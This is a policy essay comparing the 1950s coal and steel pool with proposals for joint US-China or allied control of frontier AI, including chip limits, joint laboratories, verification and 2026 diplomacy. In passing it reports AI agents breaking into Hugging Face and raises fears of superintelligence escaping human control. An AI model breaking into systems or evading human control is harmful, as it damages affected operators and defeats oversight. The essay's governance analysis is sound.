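Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig, in *Make Trade Not War?* (2008), found that trade can make war either less or more likely. In their model, two countries that trade heavily with each other lose more by fighting, so their disputes are less likely to escalate. But a country that trades with many others depends less on any one partner and loses less by fighting it. They tested this on conflicts from 1950 to 2000, using several methods to account for conflict also reducing trade, and found both effects. The effects were largest for countries close to one another.

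France and Germany are neighbours that trade heavily with each other, so this study gives some reason to think their trade helped prevent war. The study may also help explain why war broke out in 1914, since European economies were then open to trade with the whole world.

In *Triangulating Peace* (2001), Bruce Russett and John Oneal credit democracy and shared international organisations, as well as trade, with reducing conflict. They studied pairs of countries from the late nineteenth century to 1992. Each factor was associated with fewer disputes, and pairs that scored high on all three had well under half the usual risk of a dispute. They call this the Kantian peace, after the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who proposed something similar in 1795.

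The Franco-German record fits the claim that democracies rarely fight each other. In 1870 and 1914 at least one of the two governments was not democratic, and in 1940 Germany was a dictatorship. During the 1920s, when both were democracies, they did not go to war, although France sent troops into the Ruhr in 1923. By this account, West Germany's democracy could explain the peace after 1949 without the coal and steel pool. But a French minister in 1950 could not have counted on that democracy lasting, because Germany's previous one had collapsed within fifteen years.

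In *Dirty Pool* (2001), Donald Green, Soo Yeon Kim and David Yoon objected that most studies of trade and conflict compare different pairs of countries, which may differ in unmeasured ways. When they compared each pair only with itself at other times, the apparent effect of democracy and trade on disputes largely disappeared. Nathaniel Beck and Jonathan Katz replied that this method discards every pair that never had a dispute, which is most pairs, and so loses much of the evidence about peace.

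Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny argued in 2004 that conflict reduces trade but trade does not reduce conflict. Russett and Oneal, with Håvard Hegre, answered in 2010 that trade promotes peace once a study properly accounts for the size of countries and the distance between them. Erik Gartzke, in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), attributed peace to open financial markets, economic development and similar interests, and found that democracy added nothing. Allan Dafoe later traced that last finding to problems in how Gartzke handled his data.

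The evidence linking democracy to peace is stronger than the evidence linking trade to peace. Kosuke Imai and James Lo calculated in 2021 that an unmeasured cause would have to be 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs to explain away the link with democracy. That link is therefore very unlikely to be a statistical accident, but their calculation did not test whether a coal and steel pool makes peace between democracies more likely.

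### Why the studies cannot settle the Franco-German case

Governments mostly sign trade agreements with countries they expect to get along with, so members may have fewer disputes even if the agreements do nothing. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of countries, half of them friendly, with a 1 percent chance of a dispute each year, and half hostile, with a 3 percent chance. If 80 percent of the friendly pairs and 20 percent of the hostile pairs sign trade agreements, and the agreements have no effect, members will have disputes at a rate of 1.4 percent a year and non-members at 2.6 percent. The agreements will seem to have cut disputes by 46 percent, about the top of the range that Mansfield and his colleagues reported.

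They tried to deal with this by controlling for alliances, types of government and other measurable differences. That helps, but they couldn't control for things no dataset records, such as how much foreign ministers trust each other.

Selection can also run the other way. In a second paper, from 2012, Martin, Mayer and Thoenig found that countries with a high risk of conflict were more likely to sign trade agreements if they also had a lot to gain from trade. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's theory, too, countries integrate because they fear each other. If so, the statistics would understate how much agreements help. France and Germany may fit this pattern, or, given how eager Adenauer was to cooperate, they may have already decided against war.

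Because wars are rare, it is even harder to tell from a single pair of countries whether a pact prevented one. France and Germany fought three wars between 1870 and 1945. At that rate, we would expect about three more between 1952 and 2026, and the chance of none would be only about 5 percent. So something almost certainly changed. If a trade pact cut the risk of war by 90 percent, the chance of peace throughout the period would rise to about 74 percent. But anything else that cut the risk by 90 percent, such as the American guarantee or West German democracy, would make peace just as likely.

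West German democracy, the Community, NATO membership and fast-growing trade with France all arrived within about ten years, so comparing France and Germany with their own past does not help much in separating the effects of these changes. For data that start in 1950, the method Green and his colleagues preferred would drop the pair from any analysis of wars, because the two countries have not fought each other in that period.

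The ideal comparison would be a pair of countries just like France and Germany, except that they never pooled coal and steel. Japan and South Korea are perhaps the closest match. Japan ruled Korea from 1910 to 1945, both countries have had American troops on their soil for decades, and they trade heavily with each other. They had no common trade agreement until 2022 and have never shared an industry. They have not fought, but they still dispute ownership of a group of islets and quarrel over Japan's colonial rule, while France and Germany have settled their border and largely stopped arguing about the war. This is consistent with the idea that American protection prevents war between allies and that shared institutions help them get along. But the comparison is loose, because a sea separates Japan and Korea and Japan had colonised Korea.

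## Which proposals for AI resemble the coal and steel pool?

No government has put AI under a common authority, but researchers have drawn up several plans for doing so. A joint American and Chinese laboratory is closest to the coal and steel pool in purpose, because it would try to keep two rivals from fighting. A plan for the same two countries to limit everyone's use of AI chips is closer in method. Most of the other plans start with allies. By late November 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious accidents, and the American treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither country had given the other any control over its AI industry.

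### The fear of a decisive lead

After 1945, France expected Germany to overtake it. Theorists expect preventive war in that situation. Some analysts think AI could put the United States and China in a similar position.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states have good reason to stop a rival that is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. If the state building the system keeps control of it, that state can dominate its rivals, and if it loses control, everyone may suffer.

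Rival states might begin by spying on a country's AI project, then use cyberattacks to spoil its training runs, and finally bomb its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the cold war. They think it already roughly describes relations between the great powers. They want governments to keep it stable by making clear what would provoke sabotage and by building data centres far from cities. Varun Krovi, who runs the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called their paper "a call to action" in the fund's *New proposal to prevent catastrophic escalation*.

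The main criticism is that sabotage would not deter as nuclear weapons do. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state that sabotages an AI project has to strike first and guess from outside how close the project is to success. Developers can also spread training across many sites and keep copies of their models, so one strike might achieve little except to start a war between nuclear powers. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, accept that a state falling behind would be tempted to attack, but they call the idea that it could do so without a full-scale war "hotly contested". If the critics are right, nothing reliably restrains that temptation, which is an argument for removing the race itself. Hendrycks and his co-authors did not propose that.

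### One laboratory for two rivals

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, want the United States and China to jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. They rule out disarmament because a country that gave up frontier AI would also give up the medicines, inventions and wealth that might come from it, whereas giving up missiles frees money for other things.

Goldstein and Salib see an opportunity in how little it costs to copy a model. If the leading country shared its best model, the other would catch up at once. But neither could trust a promise to share, because the other might secretly build a better model and hand over a worse one. France had the same kind of commitment problem with Germany, and Goldstein and Salib also look to a shared institution to solve it.

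Goldstein and Salib propose merging the talent, knowledge and intellectual property of a leading American laboratory and a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into the new laboratory, which would develop one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also divide inference compute, the chips that run finished models, roughly equally, since a country with a good model but few chips would still be weak. Goldstein and Salib expect this to preserve the balance of power and remove the reason to attack. They also think a joint laboratory could be more careful about safety than two racing each other.

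An equal split would be a very large concession by the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems, and that China controls about 15 percent. If the split applied to all of that compute, about 30 percent of the world's total would move from the United States to China. West Germany gave France a right to buy its coal, a much smaller concession than giving France a third of the mines.

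Goldstein and Salib's plan shares the pool's aim of putting two rivals on equal terms in a strategic industry, but the institution is very different. The Community left the French and German firms separate under a common authority, whereas the joint laboratory would be a single organisation. Goldstein and Salib do not say who would appoint its head, how the two governments would settle a disagreement, or what would happen if one of them left. The treaty of 1951 covered the first two points at length. Goldstein and Salib also propose no inspections to check that neither government is running a better laboratory in secret.

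### Limits on chips and training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has warned about superintelligence for many years, wants the two countries to stop the race instead of running it together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains a draft treaty written by four of the institute's researchers. They want to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until developers know how to build it safely. They mainly fear that it would escape human control and cause human extinction. They also mention AI that weakens nuclear deterrence and tempts states to strike first.

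The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses:

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the upper limit allows, so nobody could train a model like it again, although people could go on using existing ones. The agreement would also ban some research on better algorithms, because a developer could otherwise build a more dangerous system with the same amount of computation.

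The two governments would track new chips from the factory and use police and intelligence agencies to find those already sold. Anyone with more than 16 top-end chips, which together cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have physical access to these facilities until the chips could reliably report how they were being used.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, so each would in effect have a veto, but it could admit others. Each would also keep monitoring the other through its own intelligence services. Scher and colleagues expect the two to bring in nearly every other country by offering security and access to AI and, where necessary, imposing sanctions.

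This would be joint control in the full sense, and in some respects stronger than the coal and steel pool. The High Authority could not stop a profitable steelmaker from building a mill with its own money, whereas the council could forbid a training run that a company was willing to pay for. But the council would not be supranational, because its members would be the governments themselves, not independent members who could outvote them. It would also hold the industry back, while the treaty of 1951 was meant to expand steel production. Germany could accept the pool partly because its own output would grow. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead and forgo some of AI's benefits, and that there is no political will for it yet.

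Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would allow frontier training but make access to chips depend on regulation. He took his models from the nuclear industry and proposed four institutions:

1. National regulators would review large training runs in advance, and in time might have to approve them and the release of the finished models.
2. An International AI Agency, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check that these national systems met a common standard, and would also promote research and shared benefits.
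3. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar countries without a certified system from importing the most advanced chips.
4. The United States and its allies would carry out frontier training together with private companies, at highly secure sites.

The plan is supposed to prevent unsafe, badly secured or secret training runs. National governments would still decide what their own companies could do, and the agency would judge the governments. The third institution would hold the real power, because a country that broke the rules would lose its supply of chips, which is a clear penalty for leaving. The High Authority had no penalty as strong, since it could withhold money it owed a government but could not cut off the country's coal.

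Belfield thinks this is practical because very few firms make advanced chips. Many steps in the supply chain have one to three suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the controlled nuclear goods. The scheme assumes that better AI will keep requiring more compute, and he says the case for it would be much weaker if that changed.

### Plans that start with allies

Forethought, a research organisation, has published the most detailed plan for an allied AI project. It draws on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own and run a global satellite communications system. As Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains, members invested in the system, paid to use it and received a share of the returns. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5 percent. But important decisions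 needed another 12.5 percent on top of the US share, so the United States could not take them without at least some European support.

The United States had the best technology and could have built the system alone, but it accepted these terms, mainly because it wanted a success against the Soviet Union. It also promised to renegotiate, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped its vote at 40 percent. The rival system that the Soviet Union set up in 1971 stayed small. Intelsat was therefore a way for one side to win a race, unlike the coal and steel pool, which was an agreement between former enemies.

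Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the model to AI that could do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to build its systems.

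The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and votes, and the other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them. Companies and other countries could also buy shares, but companies would not get votes. Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Choosing the AI's goals, deploying it or releasing the trained model would require two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need five of the other eight founders for these decisions, and none could pass without its support.

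Because a majority owner might take over, Forethought adds physical safeguards. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut down any of them. The project would encrypt its models and divide the pieces among the founders, six of whom would have to agree to unlock them. The coal and steel pool had no such safeguards, and France relied on votes and a court.

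The plan aims to stop any one country from controlling superintelligence and to give the project enough of a lead to slow down when necessary. Countries that stopped their own frontier training would receive cheap access, some of the shares and a promise that the members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Others would lose AI-related trade. China could join, but not as a founder, because Forethought assumes the United States would not agree to that. Forethought also suggests that some countries could threaten to attack American data centres if the United States went ahead alone, so it recognises that partners, too, may fear a decisive lead. It describes the plan as tentative and unfinished.

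Abecassis and colleagues propose a plan that the United States would not lead. The roughly thirty authors include researchers at Oxford, the Quebec institute Mila and South Korea's KAIST. They address middle-sized economies, which they call bridge powers. These countries can buy American or Chinese AI and risk having the supplier cut them off, or they can avoid it and fall behind. Abecassis and colleagues describe this as a choice between dependency and weakness. France faced a similar problem with Ruhr coke.

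One proposal is for a group of countries other than the United States and China to develop frontier models together. They would pool computing centres, researchers and expensive expert-labelled data, and govern the partnership collectively, with guaranteed access for every member. A leading training run may cost 6.6 billion dollars by 2028, up from half a billion in 2025, and few of these countries could keep paying that alone. They do have researchers, since 87 of the 100 most-cited in AI come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

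A pool of the weaker countries would differ from the 1950 plan in an important way, because it would exclude the United States and China, the countries its members fear depending on. France dealt with its dependence on Germany by joining an organisation that included Germany. A pool of the weaker countries could reduce their dependence, but it would not directly restrain the United States or China.

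Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, proposes a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. A small but growing group of companies and countries would first cooperate on secure chips and data centres and on safety research, and only then combine to build much more capable systems. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage argues that if they pooled their most powerful technology first, somebody would probably steal it. He hopes that a single project far ahead of the others could take its time.

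Sorted by what states would share and with whom, the proposals look like this:

| What states would share | Rivals from the start | Allies or a small group first |
|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | Scher and colleagues: joint tracking and inspection | Belfield: exports only to certified countries |
| Training runs | Goldstein and Salib: one laboratory; Scher and colleagues: a common limit | Forethought, Belfield, and Abecassis and colleagues: joint projects |
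| Ownership and profits | Goldstein and Salib: merged intellectual property | Forethought: shares in proportion to investment |
| Safety research | Goldstein and Salib: inside the joint laboratory | Brundage: shared before capabilities |

### Who compares AI with coal and steel?

Few writers on AI name the Community as a model. The clearest case is the German legal scholar Christian Djeffal, in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence the European Way* (2020). He discussed a declaration of cooperation on AI that 25 European countries signed in April 2018. Other governments were then talking about leading the world in AI, which some people compared to an arms race, but Djeffal thought the declaration "resembles more the community of coal and steel".

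Djeffal explained the comparison in a 2018 post on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law. The declaration covered technology and industry, then social and economic change, then law and ethics. He matched these to three stages of European integration: the coal and steel pool, the common market, and the political and social union that followed. He inferred that economic cooperation on AI could lead states to work together in other areas.

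This is Ernst Haas's theory that integration in one industry would spread to others. It has little to do with preventing war, since the signatories were already partners and nearly all belonged to the European Union. The declaration also lacked what made the Community unusual, an authority over its members.

The proposals draw on other models. Abecassis and colleagues cite CERN and Airbus, and Brundage mentions CERN, Intelsat, the International Space Station and the ITER fusion project. Rufo Guerreschi, who campaigns for an American-Chinese treaty on AI, uses the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to put nuclear technology under international control, and which the Soviet Union rejected. The comparison between AI and the coal and steel pool therefore rests on shared mechanisms, such as inspection, equal access and joint decisions. These writers do not claim to be copying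 Schuman.

One likely reason is that CERN, Airbus and Intelsat were set up to build things, as most of the AI projects would be, whereas the High Authority regulated companies that already existed. Frontier AI also has powerful private companies already, so a proposal that would regulate them has more to learn from the Community than one that would replace them with a new laboratory.

### What governments had agreed by late 2026

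Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials supported the talks because Washington could learn how far China had got and where it was vulnerable, a reason that does not depend on trust.

In September Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said it would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The name refers to AI in general, because Trump had begun calling all AI "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but kept using its own, according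 to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

China and the United States also want different things from the dialogue. A Chinese spokesman quoted in Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. Trump said in November that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, suggested the talks might cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

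The incident channel will need a lot of preparation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo explained that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which ones to share. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. This had happened that July, when hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allowed.

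*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes a November speech in which Bessent said the dialogue was now established. He expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. That would be cooperation on safety research, the least demanding kind of sharing in the proposals.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Joe Biden and Xi had agreed on a narrower version in 2024, covering the decision to use nuclear weapons. No written statement after the meeting mentioned the new understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither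 government has said how it would monitor compliance, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that they still have to decide which military operations the agreement covers.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and then global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. However, no company gave another a say over its training runs.

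On 29 September Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord on AI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it involves only one government. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, warned in a November essay that people might not keep control of superintelligence, and called on researchers to leave the "default path".

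None of this is joint control, because no body can make a rule that binds both countries, inspect a data centre in either, or stop a training run. The incident channel is most like the High Authority's right to information, but the High Authority could send inspectors into a firm, whereas each government will decide what to tell the other.

The United States and China are moving further apart on chips. The pool gave French and German mills equal access to coal, but the United States limits the chips that China can buy, and in November it added restrictions on Chinese firms renting advanced chips in overseas data centres. TechRadar also reports that Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they may buy, have fallen as China tries to make its own chips. If China needs fewer American chips, it would lose less if a future agreement like Belfield's cut it off. The Straits Times' *Trump,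 Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* listed chips and export controls among the disputes still open after the Shenzhen meeting. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

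## Would joint control of AI reduce the risk of war between rivals?

Joint control of AI could make war between the United States and China less likely, but the two countries lack most of the conditions that helped the coal and steel pool. A group of American allies would meet more of those conditions, but its members are unlikely to fight each other anyway.

Analysts disagree about whether any state would go to war over AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared a rival's decisive advantage, but gives reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war to stop work that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war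 in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and according to the paper, a state would be most likely to do so again if a rival's AI were plainly improving itself very quickly.

Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid shifts in economic power "exceedingly rare", so the fear of war over AI assumes that AI will cause one. If it doesn't, joint control would remove little risk of war, and its drawbacks would matter more.

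Six questions help compare the pooling of coal and steel with joint control of AI. Is there a physical input to control, and can members see what others do with it? What does the constrained state gain, and what would it lose by leaving? Does an outside power protect the members, and do their governments control the firms?

### Chips as the new coal

Coal and steel suited a common authority because armies needed them and nobody could easily hide a mine or a steelworks. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes similar advantages in chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power, so outsiders can detect the site. Sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, and inspectors can measure a buyer's compute. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to control because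 they are easy to copy.

Chip production is also more concentrated than western Europe's coal supply was. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. But France and West Germany had coal and iron ore on their own territory, whereas the United States and China would need the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which leads in the fast memory that AI chips use.

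China starts far behind the United States in AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Abecassis and colleagues gave China 15 percent, perhaps because they counted differently. According to Negele and colleagues, Huawei reportedly made only about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, while Chinese firms imported about a million American ones in 2024.

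A limit on chips would also weaken over time. A tank needed roughly as much steel in 1955 as in 1950, but Negele and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given AI capability falls by about a factor of three each year. Scher and colleagues propose limiting training runs to about a quarter of the computation used for DeepSeek's R1. If algorithms kept improving at the current rate, a developer who obeyed that limit could match R1 after about fifteen months, and after three years could do what used to take 27 times the limit. The draft treaty would also restrict research on algorithms, but that research is much harder to monitor than a data centre.

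Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes other ways around a limit. A developer can use a large model to teach a smaller one, or adapt an existing model with less than 1 percent of the compute it took to train. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on computers on different continents linked by ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether this method can produce models as capable as the most advanced ones.

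Many developers, including several leading Chinese ones, publish open models that anyone can download. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Scher and colleagues thought that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. So if a pool controlled only its members' models, outsiders might soon be able to match most of what it controlled.

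### What inspectors could see

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors would have to check that known data centres did what their owners declared and that nobody had hidden others. Baker and colleagues describe six methods that they think could each provide separate evidence. Three of them, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence, need little preparation, but they depend on how loyal the people involved in a violation are and how well they lie. The other three use security features inside chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

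Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how ready they are. Governments could already inspect data centres, monitor their electricity use, read cloud companies' billing records and follow chips through trade data. When the operator cooperates, software can recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power and network use, but nobody has systematically tested it on an operator who disguises the training.

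The tools a treaty would need most are less ready. Ansari cites an estimate that chips that securely meter their own use would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. If firms started at the end of 2026, such chips would be in general use between about 2032 and 2034. No one has built a prototype of a system that would let several governments approve a training run before it begins.

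For now, inspectors could do roughly what *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes and confirm the number and type of chips in a building. They would not learn from this what the chips were doing, since the same chips can run medical research or a cyberattack. The High Authority had a similarly limited view of steel.

To learn more, inspectors would have to test the models themselves, much as the Western European Union's arms agency counted tanks. Baker and colleagues think this is possible if inspectors can establish which model, data and code a developer used. They add that a model could pass every test in a treaty and still be dangerous if the drafters chose the wrong tests.

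Inspection also carries more risk than it did in 1953. An inspector in a steelworks could learn a firm's prices, but an inspector with access to a model might steal a copy. Baker and colleagues therefore prefer methods that check a claim without revealing the model, but those methods need equipment that both sides trust. Ansari thinks a state could tamper with a few chips in a laboratory but not with thousands one by one, and worries more about a backdoor that a supplier builds into a whole production run. China would have this worry about American chips.

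### What the leader would gain

West Germany gained an end to Allied controls and equal status with France by joining the coal and steel pool. The United States, which leads in AI, is under no controls that a pool could lift. China would probably gain more than the United States from an AI pool, because equal access to chips would end a shortage that American policy has created.

The United States could still gain security. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how it could persuade rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that reassuring China would be in America's interest, since even a war America won would do it great harm. They cite the Cold War, when American planners sometimes designed nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

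*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) goes further and argues that both countries would be better off if neither built superintelligence, because a race could lead to war, an AI that nobody controls, or upheaval at home. The paper calls the race a trust dilemma. Each side would prefer to hold back if the other did, but would race if it expected the other to race, so either mutual restraint or a race could last.

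The binding theory gives a rough idea of how much the leader would have to gain. If AI would raise the leader's chance of winning a war from 0.3 to 0.9, and the earlier values stay the same (δ = 0.9 and a war cost of 2), the institution must add 0.6 of value in every period under Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier's formula. That is twice as much as in the German example, and the leader must receive all of it and lose it on leaving.

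The formula is a little too strict here, because it assumes that the leader could demand 1.1 after leaving, which is more than the whole prize. If the leader can demand at most 1, the shortfall is 0.5. The pool would still have to make the prize 50% larger in every period, with the gain going to the side that was already ahead.

These numbers are only illustrations, and 0.3 is probably too low for the United States today. If the starting chance is 0.5, the formula requires 0.4, which is still more than in the German example.

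### What could make up the difference

Shared models would be very valuable, but most of that value would not discourage a state from leaving the pool, because it could take copies with it. Only continuing benefits, such as newer models and replacement chips, would give it a reason to stay. These would matter most to China. The United States, which has most of the world's compute, would lose much less by leaving. Prussia was in a similar position in the Zollverein, and it used the threat of leaving to get its way.

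Penalties could close the gap instead. With the figures above, the leader would have to lose 0.5 in every period after leaving, which is like forfeiting a deposit of 5. Patell and Guest doubt that any ordinary penalty would be large enough, because if AI makes a country much richer, a sum that looks enormous now may become trivial. They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that no realistic commitment can outweigh a state's survival.

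The remaining method is to keep the balance of power from shifting. Neither country pulls ahead if both obey the same limit on training, as Scher and colleagues propose, or receive every new model at the same time, as Goldstein and Salib propose. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier thought this method extreme, but it may be the most realistic one for AI. It works only if each side can be fairly sure that the other has no secret project.

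Patell and Guest also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it hard or impossible for the United States to use its advantage to threaten a rival's survival. These would solve the problem without the rival having to trust American intentions. But they describe the most promising mechanisms as speculative, partly because these depend on technology that does not exist yet.

### If neither side knows who will lead

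France knew in 1950 that Germany was likely to recover. With AI, the future leader may be less obvious. Suppose two evenly matched rivals compete for a prize worth 1 today and 9 in later periods. Each would win a war half the time and lose 2 by fighting. If they don't fight, each has an even chance of leading from the next period on. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 to either of them. Waiting is worth half of today's prize and an even chance of the whole prize afterwards, or 0.5 + 0.5 × 9 = 5, so neither attacks.

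The danger of war comes when the two states learn which of them will lead. If the other state fights before the leader's advantage takes effect, its expected value is 3. If it waits, it gets at most the whole prize for one last period, worth 1, so it attacks. An agreement to split the prize equally forever, signed before they learned who would lead, would have been worth 5 to each, so both have a good reason to sign early.

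But the state that pulled ahead would still be tempted to leave the agreement, because it could then take the whole prize instead of half. Uncertainty makes an agreement easier to reach than to keep. Negotiators would do best to settle the penalties for leaving before either side knows which of them will want to leave.

Patell and Guest reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They find that the United States would have a very hard time convincing a rival of its restraint if the rival were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. But a real government would probably doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy another state. The United States would then only need to keep the rival from becoming afraid enough to attack. The large American lead in chips makes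 it easier to guess who will lead in AI, though the gap in model quality is much smaller.

### The cost of leaving

If West Germany had left the Coal and Steel Community, its coal would have stayed in the Ruhr and France would have lost its right to a share. A member that left a joint AI laboratory, however, could take copies of its models and staff who knew how to make them. The more the laboratory shared, the less a member would lose by leaving once it had what it wanted.

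The location of the chips matters because a member that could not train newer models would still fall behind within months. If the United States agreed to the equal split that Goldstein and Salib propose, a large share of the chips might end up in China and would stay there if China left the pool. The pool would then have strengthened a country it could no longer restrain, which is the danger described in the binding theory.

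Governments could design chips that stop working unless other members keep renewing the licences. Ansari thinks this still needs research, and that many countries would refuse to let others switch off their data centres. Forethought's plan for an allied project relies on divided keys and shared shutdown powers, which would also need new safeguards that nobody has tried at that scale.

### No stronger protector

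American troops protected all six members of the Community and occupied one of them, West Germany. No state could protect the United States and China from each other. Neither is occupied or disarmed, so neither needs to accept limits to recover its sovereignty, as West Germany did under Adenauer. They also have no equivalent of the American officials who pushed through the treaty's anti-cartel articles when Ruhr industrialists resisted.

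The rivals' own nuclear weapons partly replace a protector. As in the German example, the weaker state attacks only if it expects its losses from a war to be less than six periods' worth of the entire prize, and its losses in a nuclear war could easily be greater. But the weaker state's main fear is that AI would let its rival find and destroy its nuclear forces, or block a counterattack, in which case its deterrent would fail. Patell and Guest point out that disabling the deterrent would be technically very difficult, since the leading state would have to be confident that almost no weapons would get through.

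Experience with nuclear treaties suggests that deterrence could make an agreement on AI easier to reach. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review by Hatz (2025), reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers also agree on what a stable balance in AI would look like.

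### Private firms

Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The High Authority made rules for privately owned steelmakers, and an AI authority could do the same for these companies. Having so few owners would help, because OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their compute from cloud companies. Inspectors who could enter those companies' data centres would reach much of the industry.

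But a government can promise only what it can make its firms do. The United States controls chip exports, but the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and does not require any company to stop a training run. The Community had a milder form of this weakness, since the treaty bound its steelmakers to their own price lists but they often ignored them.

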